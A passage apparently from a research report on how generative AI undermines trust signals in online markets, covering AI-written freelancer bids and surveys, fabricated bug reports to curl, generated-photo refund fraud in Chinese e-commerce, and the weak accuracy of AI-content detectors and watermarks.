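Siddiq and Zhang, both at UCLA, suggest that clients expect AI to even out the quality of work and therefore see less reason to pay for skill. If so, better proof of skill wouldn't fully restore its value. Price became more important while the other three kinds of information became less so, and the rise is more informative than the declines. The method divides predicted demand among all four kinds, and demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%, so some of them had to decline. The researchers also had only the profiles as they stood in March 2026, not the versions clients saw when hiring.

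### When AI makes skill easier to see

Cowgill and colleagues argue that AI can also make signals more informative. In their model, this happens when AI improves skilled people's pitches much more than unskilled people's. They cite an informal test in which the science presenter Cleo Abram and a trained artist each made pictures with and without an image model, and 3,000 people rated the results. Both did better with the model, but the artist improved more because she could ask for specific techniques. A client could therefore have identified the artist more easily from the AI-assisted pictures than from the unassisted ones. The test included only one artist and one novice, so it illustrates the idea but provides little evidence of how common this is.

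In the researchers' own experiments, ChatGPT helped less skilled writers slightly more on average, although the estimate was only weakly significant. Cowgill said in the interview with Benzell and Fradkin that the Freelancer.com studies seem to show the same harmful pattern. A demanding sample of the work would let experts stand out more than a 90-word proposal does.

### Art commissions sold as hand-drawn

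Someone who commissions a hand-drawn portrait is partly paying for a particular artist's time and judgement, but the finished picture no longer proves that the artist put them into it. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of AI-generated commissions sold as handmade. The best-known cases involve a large company that buys art directly rather than through a marketplace.

In August 2023 Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Dungeons & Dragons*, said it hadn't known that an illustrator had used AI on pictures for one of its books, and that it would forbid this in future. In January 2024 it insisted that people had made a promotional image for its card game *Magic: The Gathering*, then conceded that the image, which came from an outside supplier, contained some AI-made components. Neither case establishes an intent to defraud. But a company that regularly commissions art missed AI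 use twice, so someone buying a single pet portrait has little chance of noticing it.

If an expert charged $30 to examine the file for a $60 portrait, the check would raise the client's cost by half, so most clients will rely on their own impression of whether the work is AI-generated. Mistaken impressions harm honest illustrators. In December 2022, moderators of Reddit's largest art forum banned an illustrator whose painting looked AI-generated to them, even though the illustrator offered to show the original Photoshop file.

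### Survey answers written by models

Research marketplaces such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk pay people small sums to answer surveys or do short tasks. Generated opinions are worthless to a researcher who wants to know what people think, even though other generated work, such as a logo, may still be good.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model. The sample was small, and summarising is an unusually tempting task to give to a model. In a later survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of Prolific participants admitted using such tools to help answer open-ended questions. Some of them may have used the tools only to tidy up the wording of their own opinions.

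Software can also take the whole survey. Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, questions researchers include to catch bots and careless people. It cost about 5 cents per survey, while a typical payment was $1.50. This shows the fraud is feasible and potentially profitable, but not how many real survey responses come from such software.

The researcher usually pays for checking. A survey of 1,000 people at $1.50 each costs $1,500, and a live video check at $3 a person would triple the bill. If 10% of the answers were fake, the researcher would lose only $150 in payments, but the false answers could distort the findings, which may matter much more. Cheaper measures can help reduce casual use of language models. Veselovsky and colleagues found that asking workers not to use them and making it harder to copy and paste cut use by about half. Neither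 measure would do much to stop software that reads the screen and types its own answers.

### Bug reports and curl's decision to stop paying

A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report security flaws in a company's or project's software, often through a platform such as HackerOne. The report is the work they deliver, and the company or project has to check whether the flaw is real before it can refuse to pay.

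Curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, began offering bounties through HackerOne in April 2019. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), examines one AI-generated report. The function it identified as the cause didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the log of the crash was made up. Some people who submit such reports may be trying to cheat, while others probably believe the model's output, but checking the reports takes the same work either way.

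In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about 5% of that year's reports had identified a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. Even at three people and half an hour each, that is 30 hours of work for every real flaw, much of it done by volunteers.

The curl project first asked people reporting bugs to declare whether they had used AI, but after a few reports they stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't work either, because they could open new accounts. Curl stopped paying for bug reports on 31 January 2026, which *The end of the curl bug-bounty* calls "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

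The made-up reports had almost disappeared by spring, but the workload remained. By April, reports were arriving at slightly more than twice the 2025 rate, most of them written with help from AI, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Their quality was high, but only one of that week's seven was a real vulnerability, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. By October, Stenberg estimated that each report took hours to days and noted that better reports take longer to assess. Ending the payments removed the financial reason to invent flaws, but AI tools also improved during those months, so it is hard to say which did more to reduce the made-up reports.

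Companies with paid security staff have struggled with AI-generated reports too. GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its open-source products after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Pausing a bounty saves reviewers' time, but people who find real flaws lose a reason to report them.

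### Asking for more than a finished file

Clients and marketplaces can ask for other evidence, but somebody has to pay for it:

| Response | What it can show | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches and layered files | How the work developed | The freelancer |
| Live call or test | What the freelancer can do on the spot | Both sides, in time |
| Paid trial or staged payments | The quality of an early part of the job | The client |
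| Charge for each application | That the applicant thinks the job is worth the fee | Applicants, especially newcomers |

An honest illustrator can easily provide sketches and layered files, since they usually exist already. But these are now weaker evidence that a person drew the picture, because an image model can turn a finished picture into a plausible rough sketch. A recording of the whole drawing process is harder to fake, but it is a lot to ask for on a $20 order.

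In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations and perhaps live tests for more valuable jobs. She also suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. On a $110 coding job, trying three freelancers this way would cost $33, including $22 for the two the client didn't keep. That may be worthwhile, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that clients placed $97 more value on a freelancer at the 80th percentile of ability than on one at the 20th. For a $20 portrait, avoiding a bad hire probably wouldn't be worth the time spent comparing samples.

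Staged payments also limit what a client can lose. If the client pays for a $1,000 website in five equal parts, a freelancer who delivers unusable generated code can take $200 before the client stops. Upwork and Freelancer.com let clients divide jobs into milestones. Staged payment works best when the client can judge each part, which is difficult with code because it may look fine until hundreds of people use it.

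Charging for applications is meant to discourage mass bidding. In 2023 Freelancer.com gave free members six bids a month and sold plans with 50 bids for $4.99 or 100 for $8.95, so a bid cost 9 or 10 cents. That is too little to deter someone who stands to make $100 from a job, since winning one job in 1,000 would cover the cost of the bids. The $8.95 plan also included the AI writing tool, which helped members use their larger allowance faster.

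A higher charge per application, like a high registration fee, could deter legitimate newcomers. If each application cost $1.50, a well-reviewed freelancer who won one job in ten would pay $15 per job won, while a newcomer who won one in 200 would pay $300, however good their work was.

Marketplaces' rules on AI differ according to what they sell. Upwork and Fiverr generally allow freelancers to use it, subject to their agreement with the client. In February 2025 Fiverr launched a service that lets freelancers train an AI model on their own work and sell what it produces. VGen, a site for art commissions, bans AI-generated art. The ban means clients don't have to ask about AI on every order, and it gives deceived clients clear grounds for complaint. But it doesn't make generated art easier to recognise, so VGen still has to decide whom to believe when a client suspects AI and the artist denies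 it.

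## Refund claims backed by generated evidence

Marketplaces also have to decide whom to believe when a buyer reports that a lamp arrived broken. Often the only evidence is the buyer's photo. If the marketplace accepts the photo, it may grant a refund without return, which lets the buyer keep the lamp. Chinese platforms call this "refund only".

### Why marketplaces accept a photo instead of the item

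Suppose a broken lamp is worthless to the seller and getting it back costs $9 in postage and handling. Demanding a return wastes $9 whenever the buyer is honest. When the buyer is lying, the demand saves the full price of the lamp, provided the liar gives up. If f is the share of claims that are false, R the cost of a return and V the price of the item, demanding returns saves money overall when

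f > R/(R + V)

| Price of the item | Share of false claims above which returns pay |
|---|---|
| $3 | 75% |
| $20 | 31% |
| $200 | 4% |

Marketplaces can tolerate many false claims on cheap goods before requiring returns becomes worthwhile. They often don't require returns of fresh fruit either, even at higher prices, because inspecting the returned fruit proves little. A durian that was perfect on delivery may be rotten after several days in the post.

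The company that makes this calculation doesn't always pay for the mistakes. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) describes merchants who have to absorb the losses from refund-only claims and can't opt out. The researchers also compared the policies of 14 services, including Amazon, eBay and Walmart, and found that all of them allow refunds without a return in some circumstances.

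Fraudsters could always damage an item themselves before claiming a refund. Merchants told the researchers about buyers who ripped holes in clothes or broke mirrors before photographing them. But this left the buyer with an item worth very little, whereas a dress that is ripped only in a generated photo can still be worn or sold. Generated evidence therefore makes false claims more profitable as well as easier to make.

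Some merchants who don't want an item back ask the buyer to destroy it. This works a bit like Spence's costly signal, because an honest buyer loses only an item they didn't want, while a cheat loses one they hoped to keep. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), a *Workers' Daily* report, describes a clothes seller, Li Ran, who made such an agreement with a buyer. In the buyer's photo, the cut's jagged edge was suspiciously regular, and the dress was missing its bow and pattern. When Li listed these problems, the buyer withdrew the claim, then filed it again the next day and asked the platform to step in. Li refused the refund, but the platform paid it anyway.

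### From the photo to the appeal

Procedures differ between Chinese platforms, but a typical claim in the interviews by Zhang and colleagues goes roughly like this:

1. The buyer describes the fault and uploads a photo.
2. Software looks at details such as the price, the wording and the buyer's record, and may approve the refund immediately.
3. Otherwise the merchant replies, and can ask for more evidence or offer an exchange.
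4. If they can't agree, either side can ask the platform's staff to decide.
5. A merchant who loses can appeal, for example with footage of the packing.

The buyer submits the generated photo at the first step, but it may not matter much until a person looks at it. Until then, a crude fake probably works as well as a good one. One platform worker said the chatbots can analyse text but not pictures, and a fruit seller complained that a single sentence from the buyer can be enough.

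A convincing picture helps more at the third and fourth steps. A worker at Dewu, a shopping platform, said staff approve a claim by default unless they can point out a problem with it. Buyers can also add forged messages in which the merchant seems to have agreed to a refund. A worker at Meituan, a food delivery platform, said that telling buyers a picture might be AI-made was "just a stalling tactic", because staff had no way to check further.

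The study's best-known detail, that claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) go through almost automatically, comes from one outside contractor who handled after-sales cases for Taobao. A worker for Dewu, another marketplace, thought that refund-only claims generally shouldn't be automatic. The contractor's account is good evidence that such a rule existed somewhere, but not that Chinese platforms share it.

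Merchants often give in before the appeal. The fruit seller makes about 1 yuan of profit per order. If the fruit sells for 20 yuan, one false refund wipes out the profit from 19 honest orders, but spending an hour fighting it could easily cost more. Buyers can also threaten to post the fake picture in a bad review, which would lower the shop's rating and its place in search results. A merchant who sells clothes and fresh produce said it is cheaper to pay when such a buyer wants 10 yuan.

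An appeal can also come too late. One merchant said it is very hard to recover the money if a shop finds problems with an item only after the platform has refunded the buyer and closed the case. A toy seller got 50 yuan back only after the media took an interest.

Chinese shoppers mostly pay the platform by bank debit or mobile wallet, so they have to settle refund disputes with the platform. In countries where people pay by credit card, a buyer whose claim is rejected can still file a chargeback. A marketplace that rejects more claims may have to defend some of those rejections to the cardholder's bank and pay a dispute fee each time.

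### Interviews with merchants and platform workers

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 29 people for an average of 48 minutes each. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms, with one person in both groups. The researchers sorted the schemes they heard about into four phases:

| Phase | What interviewees described | Use of generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Before shipment | Groups with many accounts collect discounts and postage subsidies | Invented shopping histories |
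| Dispute | Buyers claim mould, cracks or leaks | Pictures of the fault |
| Return | The platform refunds the buyer before the merchant can inspect the return | Pictures that trigger the early refund |
| Communication | Buyers threaten bad reviews or complaints to regulators | Pictures to publish with the threat |

The evidence is strongest for the dispute phase, where platform workers and merchants gave specific examples, such as mould on durians and a plastic phone case that had supposedly snapped neatly in half. It is weakest for invented shopping histories, since the paper doesn't quote anyone who had seen one. Many of the other tricks don't need AI. For instance, some buyers send an item back to get an early refund, then ask the courier to bring the parcel back.

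The fruit seller also found that someone had used one manipulated photo to claim compensation from four shops at the same time. Like the people behind the fake boutiques that used the same photo of "Mabel & Daisy", this buyer presumably expected nobody to compare the pictures.

Interviews are useful for learning how a claim moves through a platform and why merchants pay claims they don't believe, but they can't show how common the fraud is. The researchers deliberately chose people who had dealt with refund fraud, and seven of the 13 platform workers had worked for the same company, Pinduoduo.

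The researchers also did not interview buyers or examine a sample of refund photos. A merchant who calls a picture fake may be wrong. One clothing seller rejected a claim because they believed a zipper sewn into a new garment couldn't come off, but factories do make mistakes. Some of the reported frauds may have been honest complaints, and merchants will also have missed some fakes.

### The durian case in Hengshan

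A criminal case in Hengshan county, Hunan province, provides firmer evidence. According to *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV's news service (央视新闻), a man surnamed Tan placed more than 100 orders in four months, mostly for expensive fruit. He used AI editing software to make the fruit look rotten or mouldy, claimed refunds without returning it, and sold the undamaged fruit cheaply online and to friends.

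The court counted 60 durians of about 5 kilograms each and five boxes of cherries, worth a little over 16,000 yuan (about $2,300) in total. The average was roughly 250 yuan per item, far above the 20-yuan limit. If each order was for one item, he kept the fruit from at most 65% of the more than 100 orders. 肖 counts every order as a fraudulent refund, but the CCTV report doesn't explain what happened to the other orders.

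Police found 75 phones in Tan's home. If he ran a separate account on each, he placed fewer than two orders per account on average, and few of those accounts would have had a suspicious refund history. The generated pictures were probably the cheapest part of the operation. At 100 yuan each, the phones would have cost 7,500 yuan, nearly half the value of the fruit.

A platform reported Tan to the police in January 2026 after noticing frequent orders of the same kind of fruit. A merchant who had lost one durian couldn't have seen that pattern. The police then traced network addresses, compared records and recovered evidence of AI editing from the devices. The use of AI is therefore much better documented in this case than in most of the fake-shop cases, where the evidence for it is how the pictures look.

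Tan repaid the full amount before the verdict. The court convicted him of fraud, sentenced him to a year in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan. A judge explained that the offence would normally have brought six to nine months in prison, possibly suspended, but Tan already had a fraud conviction from 2024.

Smaller cases may never reach court. China Daily (2025) describes a citrus seller whose daughter complained about suspicious refund photos. The platform replied that it couldn't tell whether AI had made them, and the orders came to less than 1,000 yuan, too little for a fraud case. At 20 yuan a claim, a buyer could cheat the same seller 49 times without reaching that amount. The combined losses of several victims could reach it, but someone would first have to connect them.

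### Claims by hosts, sellers and couriers

Hosts can also invent damage. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Airbnb host in New York had accused a guest of causing more than £12,000 of damage. The guest pointed out that a crack in a coffee table looked different in two of the host's photos, and said someone had altered them. Airbnb first told her to pay £5,314, but accepted her appeal after the newspaper asked about the case. The inconsistency is good evidence that something was wrong with the photos, but nobody publicly established how the host made them.

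*Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image* (Walker, 2026) reports a later case in which the picture showed an overflowing toilet. A guest who has already left can't go back and photograph the bathroom. Photos taken at checkout would help, but a dishonest guest could generate those too.

In all these disputes, the person making the claim, such as the buyer with the lamp or the host with the flat, controls the object an investigator would need to see. But a £12,000 claim was always worth some effort to fake, so the ease of AI generation probably matters more when hosts charge guests £50 for a stain.

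Sellers can misuse images too. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used for Fraudulent Refunds and Review Manipulation in Chinese E-Commerce* (2025), a machine-written summary of news reports, mentions sellers who used AI images to suppress bad reviews. By inference, a seller who shipped a cracked lamp could also generate a photo of it looking intact before dispatch, so marketplaces can't solve the problem simply by trusting sellers' pictures more than buyers'.

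Couriers submit photos as proof of delivery. In December 2025 a customer in Austin, Texas, posted one from a DoorDash driver that appeared to be an AI-generated image of a bag outside the customer's front door. The driver had marked the order as delivered immediately after accepting it. DoorDash removed the driver's account. The impossible timing was useful evidence even without an analysis of the image, and a marketplace can also compare the photo with the location of the courier's phone.

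### Asking for a video or the original file

Many merchants respond to a suspicious photo by asking for a video from several angles. One platform worker interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said buyers usually can't fake one, and another thought AI couldn't keep small details consistent from every side. Both clues become less reliable as models improve, and the researchers warn that injection attacks, like those used on selfie checks, can defeat real-time video too.

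The price of generating video is still a small obstacle. At Google's price of $1 for ten seconds of video, a fraudster with a one-in-five chance of a $20 refund would make about $3 per attempt on average, before account costs. For a 20-yuan claim with the same odds, the video would cost more than the expected refund of about 57 cents. But a platform that approves such small claims automatically doesn't require a video.

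A live video call in which staff ask the buyer to turn a lamp over is harder to fake than a photo. If the employee costs $20 an hour and the call takes six minutes, the check costs $2. That is reasonable for a $200 lamp but hard to justify for a $3 phone case.

Staff can also inspect a photo's metadata, such as the device and time, which the camera saves with the file. Missing metadata is weak evidence of fraud. Wang Jialin, a Beijing lawyer quoted by 肖, points out that platforms often compress uploaded pictures, which can remove metadata from honest buyers' photos too. Metadata is also easy to forge, because nothing in an ordinary file securely ties it to the camera.

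Visible AI labels are similarly weak because people can remove them. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that the shop's detection tool mainly looked for watermarks and found nothing once someone had removed them. The citrus seller's daughter also complained that watermarks come off easily.

### Required returns and codes on the product

Sellers can test a damage claim better by asking for the item back than by asking for another picture. A seller of clothes and household goods told Zhang and colleagues that dishonest buyers turn down returns and exchanges because "they want money". A buyer who has invented the damage would have to send back an undamaged item or damage it first.

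Requiring a return doesn't prevent fraud if the platform pays the refund before the merchant inspects the item. Some buyers send back a counterfeit, or have the courier return the parcel to them, after they have been refunded. Waiting for the inspection prevents this, but honest buyers then get their money later and may have to pay for a replacement in the meantime.

Partial refunds leave another gap, since most of the 14 services the researchers compared allow them. Suppose a collector buys a $200 trading card on eBay, edits a crease into a photo of it and offers to keep the card in exchange for an $80 refund. The seller may accept to avoid the trouble of a return. If the seller insists on a return, the buyer can send back a worn copy of the same card. A clear record of the original card's tiny printing flaws would help the seller prove the swap.

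Some merchants attach a code to each item and can scan it in the buyer's photo. Zhang and colleagues recommend going further by putting random patterns or a different QR code on every package. This should stop people from submitting a picture they found online or using the same photo to claim refunds from several shops, because each shop would expect its own code.

The researchers argue that such marks are hard to fake for someone who hasn't seen them. But a buyer who falsely claims that a lamp arrived broken has the lamp and its code, so they can photograph both and ask a model to add a crack without changing the code. The code only shows which item is in the picture, not whether the damage is real. A seal that changes irreversibly when an item gets too warm or takes a hard knock would be better evidence of damage, but it would add to the cost of every parcel.

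### Customer risk scores

A platform can also judge a claim by the customer's past orders, refunds and changes of address rather than by the picture. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that ordinary accounts get their first few refunds approved directly. This is convenient for honest customers and cheap for the platform, but it also lets a fraudster get a few false claims approved on each new account. If an account costs $1 and its first two $20 claims succeed, the fraudster gains $39 minus the cost of the pictures and can then abandon the account.

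The score works better if the platform can connect accounts that share an address or a device. Merchants can't do this, since they see only a buyer's history with their own shop. Some merchants share suspicious pictures and names in chat groups, but an innocent customer named there has little chance to object.

Platforms could combine their records, but ten of the 29 interviewees thought privacy rules were an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues suggest sharing only anonymised warning signs and image fingerprints (short codes computed from each picture). Fingerprints can catch a reused photo, while warning signs could flag a customer who claims refunds for rotten cherries on three platforms in one week. The scheme would still need rules for how long a warning lasts and how a customer can correct it.

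### Changes to refund-only rules in China

Pinduoduo introduced refund-only claims in 2021, and Taobao and JD.com followed at the end of 2023. Merchants protested, and in August 2024 Taobao stopped intervening automatically against shops with a rating of at least 4.8 out of 5. The change gave highly rated shops more freedom, but it also made each bad review more damaging, because a buyer who can push a shop below 4.8 can threaten its protection as well as its sales.

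In April 2025, Chinese media reported that several large platforms, including Pinduoduo, Taobao, JD.com and Douyin, would let merchants decide on refunds once the goods had arrived. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used for E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2025) mentions stricter policies and legal action, and OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) reports that authorities launched detection tools. Both OECD entries are machine-written summaries with no figures on whether the measures worked.

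The change seems to have been incomplete. The interviews published in 2026 still describe automatic approvals, and Li Ran's platform overruled her refusal in a case reported that August. Platforms may apply the new approach only to some claims, or intervene whenever a buyer asks. Merchants may also keep paying to protect their ratings, even when nobody forces them to.

Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, proposes that software handle small, ordinary claims first, while people review large orders, new accounts and customers who often ask for refunds. Reviewers would compare the buyer's photo with the merchant's packing video and the delivery record. This concentrates staff time on larger losses, but a fraudster can respond by filing many small claims from accounts that have made a few honest purchases.

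### What stricter proof costs honest buyers

An honest buyer may have less evidence than a dishonest one. Most people don't film themselves opening a parcel because they don't expect the item to be broken, while someone planning a false claim can prepare whatever evidence the rules require. Merchants in the interviews were suspicious of buyers who said they had already thrown the item away, but it is normal to throw away some items, such as rotten fruit.

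Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 claims of $20 each, and 5% are false. It then requires an unboxing video, which stops 400 of the 500 false claims and saves merchants $8,000. If one honest buyer in ten has no video, the marketplace also rejects 950 valid claims, and honest buyers lose $19,000, more than twice what the rule saves from fraud.

A genuine video may not settle a refund claim either. In *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked* (O’Hanlon, 2026), an insurance investigator worries that people are dismissing real footage as AI. The comment was about insurance claims, but a marketplace buyer whose item has an unusual-looking crack could face the same suspicion.

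Wrongly rejecting a food complaint can be dangerous as well as unfair. Food Safety News' *AI being used to file fake food complaints, says Food Alert* (2026) describes refund claims across the UK that use manipulated images of mould, undercooked meat and foreign objects. A restaurant that comes to distrust such pictures may ignore a customer who really received raw chicken. Checking the kitchen makes sense even when the claim looks doubtful.

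A police officer told 央视新闻 that several platforms had marked Hengshan county as high-risk, and merchants stopped sending durians and cherries to any address there. Blocking the whole county was easy for merchants and required no photo analysis, but because of one man's orders, thousands of honest people could no longer get the fruit delivered.

Wu's proposal would distribute the burden less crudely, but new customers would bear more of it than regular ones. For example, a customer who received rotten cherries in their first order would have to wait for a human reviewer, and the cherries would look worse by then than when they arrived.

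## Detecting generated content and the controls that work without detection

If software could reliably recognise generated photos and text, marketplaces could question only the suspicious claims. Companies already sell such detectors and advertise almost perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists examples, including 99.98% for a Pangram product and 99.76% for GPTZero. Results from outside researchers vary much more. In some tests, a detector raises almost no false alarms, and in others it misses most of the fakes.

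### How text detectors work

Language models tend to choose likely next words, so their writing is often more predictable than a person's. Some detectors measure this directly by running a text through a language model and calculating how unlikely each word is. Others are trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) argues that these trained detectors also rely mostly on predictability when the text comes from an unfamiliar model.

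Careful human writing is also predictable, so detectors can mistake it for generated text. At its default setting, one detector in Smirnov's study flagged 70% of formal essays by native English-speaking students and a third of a sample of newspaper journalism. Correcting the grammar in essays by non-native speakers raised their scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when Smirnov made a language model choose less likely words, 86 of 100 previously caught texts passed as human. A marketplace using this detector could suspect a buyer who words a complaint carefully and trust a fraudster who asks the model for odd phrasing.

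The false alarm rate also depends heavily on which detector is used. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a free version of Pangram's detector to flag 1% of human text in a standard test. On web pages from before 2022, which people had almost certainly written, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. In a random sample of 20,100 such pages, the free version flagged 1,593 and Pangram's paid detector flagged 2. A marketplace can run the same test cheaply on the years of reviews and messages it has from before ChatGPT.

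A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss many fakes. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a detector for AI-written reviews of scientific papers. It caught 91% of the reviews written by models it had trained on, but 67% of those written by other models. The 99.98% that Schäfer and colleagues reported for shop and service reviews is an F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The same detector scored 41% on film reviews from another collection and 30% on Reddit posts. It still scored above 99% on reviews from three unfamiliar models, but the researchers had given those models the same prompts, and a fraudster will write different ones.

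Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 500 articles that Pangram had flagged through GPTZero, which classified 108 of them as human-written. Partly AI-written text, such as a customer's review that ChatGPT has tidied up, is especially hard to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on university application essays from before ChatGPT. False alarms were rare when only clear cases of AI writing were counted, but rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence results were included.

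Reviews and complaints are also harder to judge because they are short. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and a 50-word review has about 300 characters.

### How image detectors work

Many image detectors learn the small regularities that image models leave in the pixels. Others compress a picture and rebuild it, as many image models do, because a picture made by such a model tends to change less in the process than a photo does. General-purpose AI models can also judge whether the scene in a picture makes sense.

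*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photos. Most of the researchers work at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company.

| Detectors | Fakes caught | Genuine photos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten image detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Six AI models specialised in forgery, average | 38.7% | 17.8% |
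| Eight general-purpose AI models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall | 60.0% | 1.6% |

All ten image detectors did worse on this test than on older ones. One averaged 95% on the older tests but got 61% on this one, where guessing would get 50%. Newer general-purpose models may do better than the eight in the table. The test images also aren't a sample of refund photos, since only 17% of the fakes showed commerce or everyday life.

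The result most relevant to refunds is that detectors often missed small edits. The researchers had the original photo for 20 of the edited images, and for 17 of these most detectors accepted both versions. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photo and submitted it as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 detectors could tell the edited photo from the original. Adding a crack to a photo of a lamp is a similar kind of edit.

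General-purpose models also relied on clues around the picture. Their average success rate fell by 45 percentage points on 12 posts after cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and the text describing the scene. Photos submitted with refund claims usually have neither clue.

### What compression does to detectors

Marketplaces compress uploaded pictures to save space, which can make genuine photos look fake to detectors. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) found that WebP, a common image format for websites, raised one detection method's scores for genuine photos by about one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a detector set to flag 1% of uncompressed genuine photos would flag about 9% of them after compression. The paper's correction removed most of this shift, but it also lowered the scores of compressed fakes, making them harder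 to catch.

Compression also weakened the leading detector in *TextRich* (2026), a test of generated images that contain text. A forged receipt or chat screenshot may therefore be harder to detect after the marketplace compresses it.

File formats can distort tests of image detectors. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector seemed to improve when the researchers compressed the pictures heavily, but about half of this improvement disappeared when they saved all the pictures the same way before compressing them. *Déjà VAE* (2026) also found that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work on pictures found online.

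### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose a marketplace receives a million refund claims, 1% of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It would flag 9,000 fake claims and 49,500 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged claims would be honest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
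| Fake claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All claims | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 15% of the alarms, 9,000 of 58,500, are correct. If each claim is worth $20 and the marketplace rejects every flagged one, it stops $180,000 of fraud and wrongly denies honest buyers $990,000. With the error rates Yu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 28% of the alarms would be correct, but the model would miss 4,000 of the 10,000 fakes.

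The same detector is much more useful where fraud is common. If 20% of the claims from a group of suspicious accounts are fake, 82% of the claims the detector flags in that group are fake. Marketplaces therefore get more out of a detector by using it after other checks than by running it on everyone. They could then require a flagged buyer to return the item, which tests the claim without assuming the detector is right.

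Even when a detector correctly flags content, it shows only that somebody used AI, not that they committed fraud. By August 2026, about 24% of the web pages studied by Visokay and colleagues contained text that AI had written or edited. An honest buyer may use AI to translate a complaint or brighten a dark photo. Detection may also miss dishonest buyers, since they can make false claims without using AI.

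### Watermarks, signed photos and China's labels

AI companies and camera makers can also mark files when they create them, so that nobody has to guess from the pixels later.

| Mark | What its presence suggests | What can happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | AI made or edited the picture | Cropping removes it |
| Invisible watermark | A participating company's model made or edited the picture | It can survive mild compression, but heavier editing may destroy it |
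| Label in the metadata | The software that saved the file declared AI use | Uploading or taking a screenshot often deletes it |
| Signed camera record | A particular camera took the picture and nobody has secretly changed it since | Compression can delete the record or stop it matching the picture |

A missing watermark is weak evidence that content wasn't AI-generated. Ferrara points out that people can remove or weaken watermarks, and that some tools never add them. A fraudster can choose one of those tools. A marketplace that treats a watermark as proof of fraud would mostly catch careless fraudsters and honest people who saw no reason to hide their use of AI.

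Signed camera records come closer to showing whether a refund claim is true. The camera computes a short fingerprint of the picture and signs it with a secret key, so a picture edited to add a crack no longer matches its signature. Google's Pixel 10 phones have done this since 2025. But a signature can't show what was in front of the camera, so a buyer could photograph a generated picture on a good screen. Signing systems can also fail. In 2025 Nikon suspended its service and cancelled its certificates after a photographer got a camera to sign a picture that wasn't authentic. And if marketplaces required signed photos, buyers with older or cheaper phones would find it harder to get refunds.

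Since September 2025, China has required AI services to put visible labels on content that could mislead the public, and to record its origin in the metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata and tell users when something is, or may be, AI-generated. The rules forbid malicious removal of labels, but a user can ask an AI service for a version without the visible label if the service explains the user's duties and keeps a record for at least six months. The record could help police trace a picture later, though it doesn't help a merchant who has two days to answer a claim.

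Labels also don't help much if the platform ignores them. A merchant told Zhang and colleagues that false pictures in bad reviews hurt the shop even when the pictures were labeled as AI-generated.

### Controls that leave the content aside

A marketplace can make fraud unprofitable without knowing how anyone made a picture. In the profit formula, p is the chance of success, V the gain, c the cost of the fake, A the cost of an account and k the number of attempts it survives. Detection mainly lowers p. Other controls work on the rest of the formula, or lower p without judging the content:

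| Control | Main effect on the fraudster | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payout delays and reserves | Lower p for fraudulent sellers | Sellers with little cash |
| Fees and deposits | Raise A or c, or add a penalty | People who sell little |
| Limits on new accounts | Lower V | Newcomers who sell well |
| Proof tied to an object | Lowers p | Small makers, and buyers who have to return things |
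| Links between accounts | Lower k | People who share devices or addresses |
| Shared fraud databases | Lower k | People on the list by mistake |
| Proof-of-person credentials | Raise A | People who can't or won't enrol |

### Payout delays and reserves

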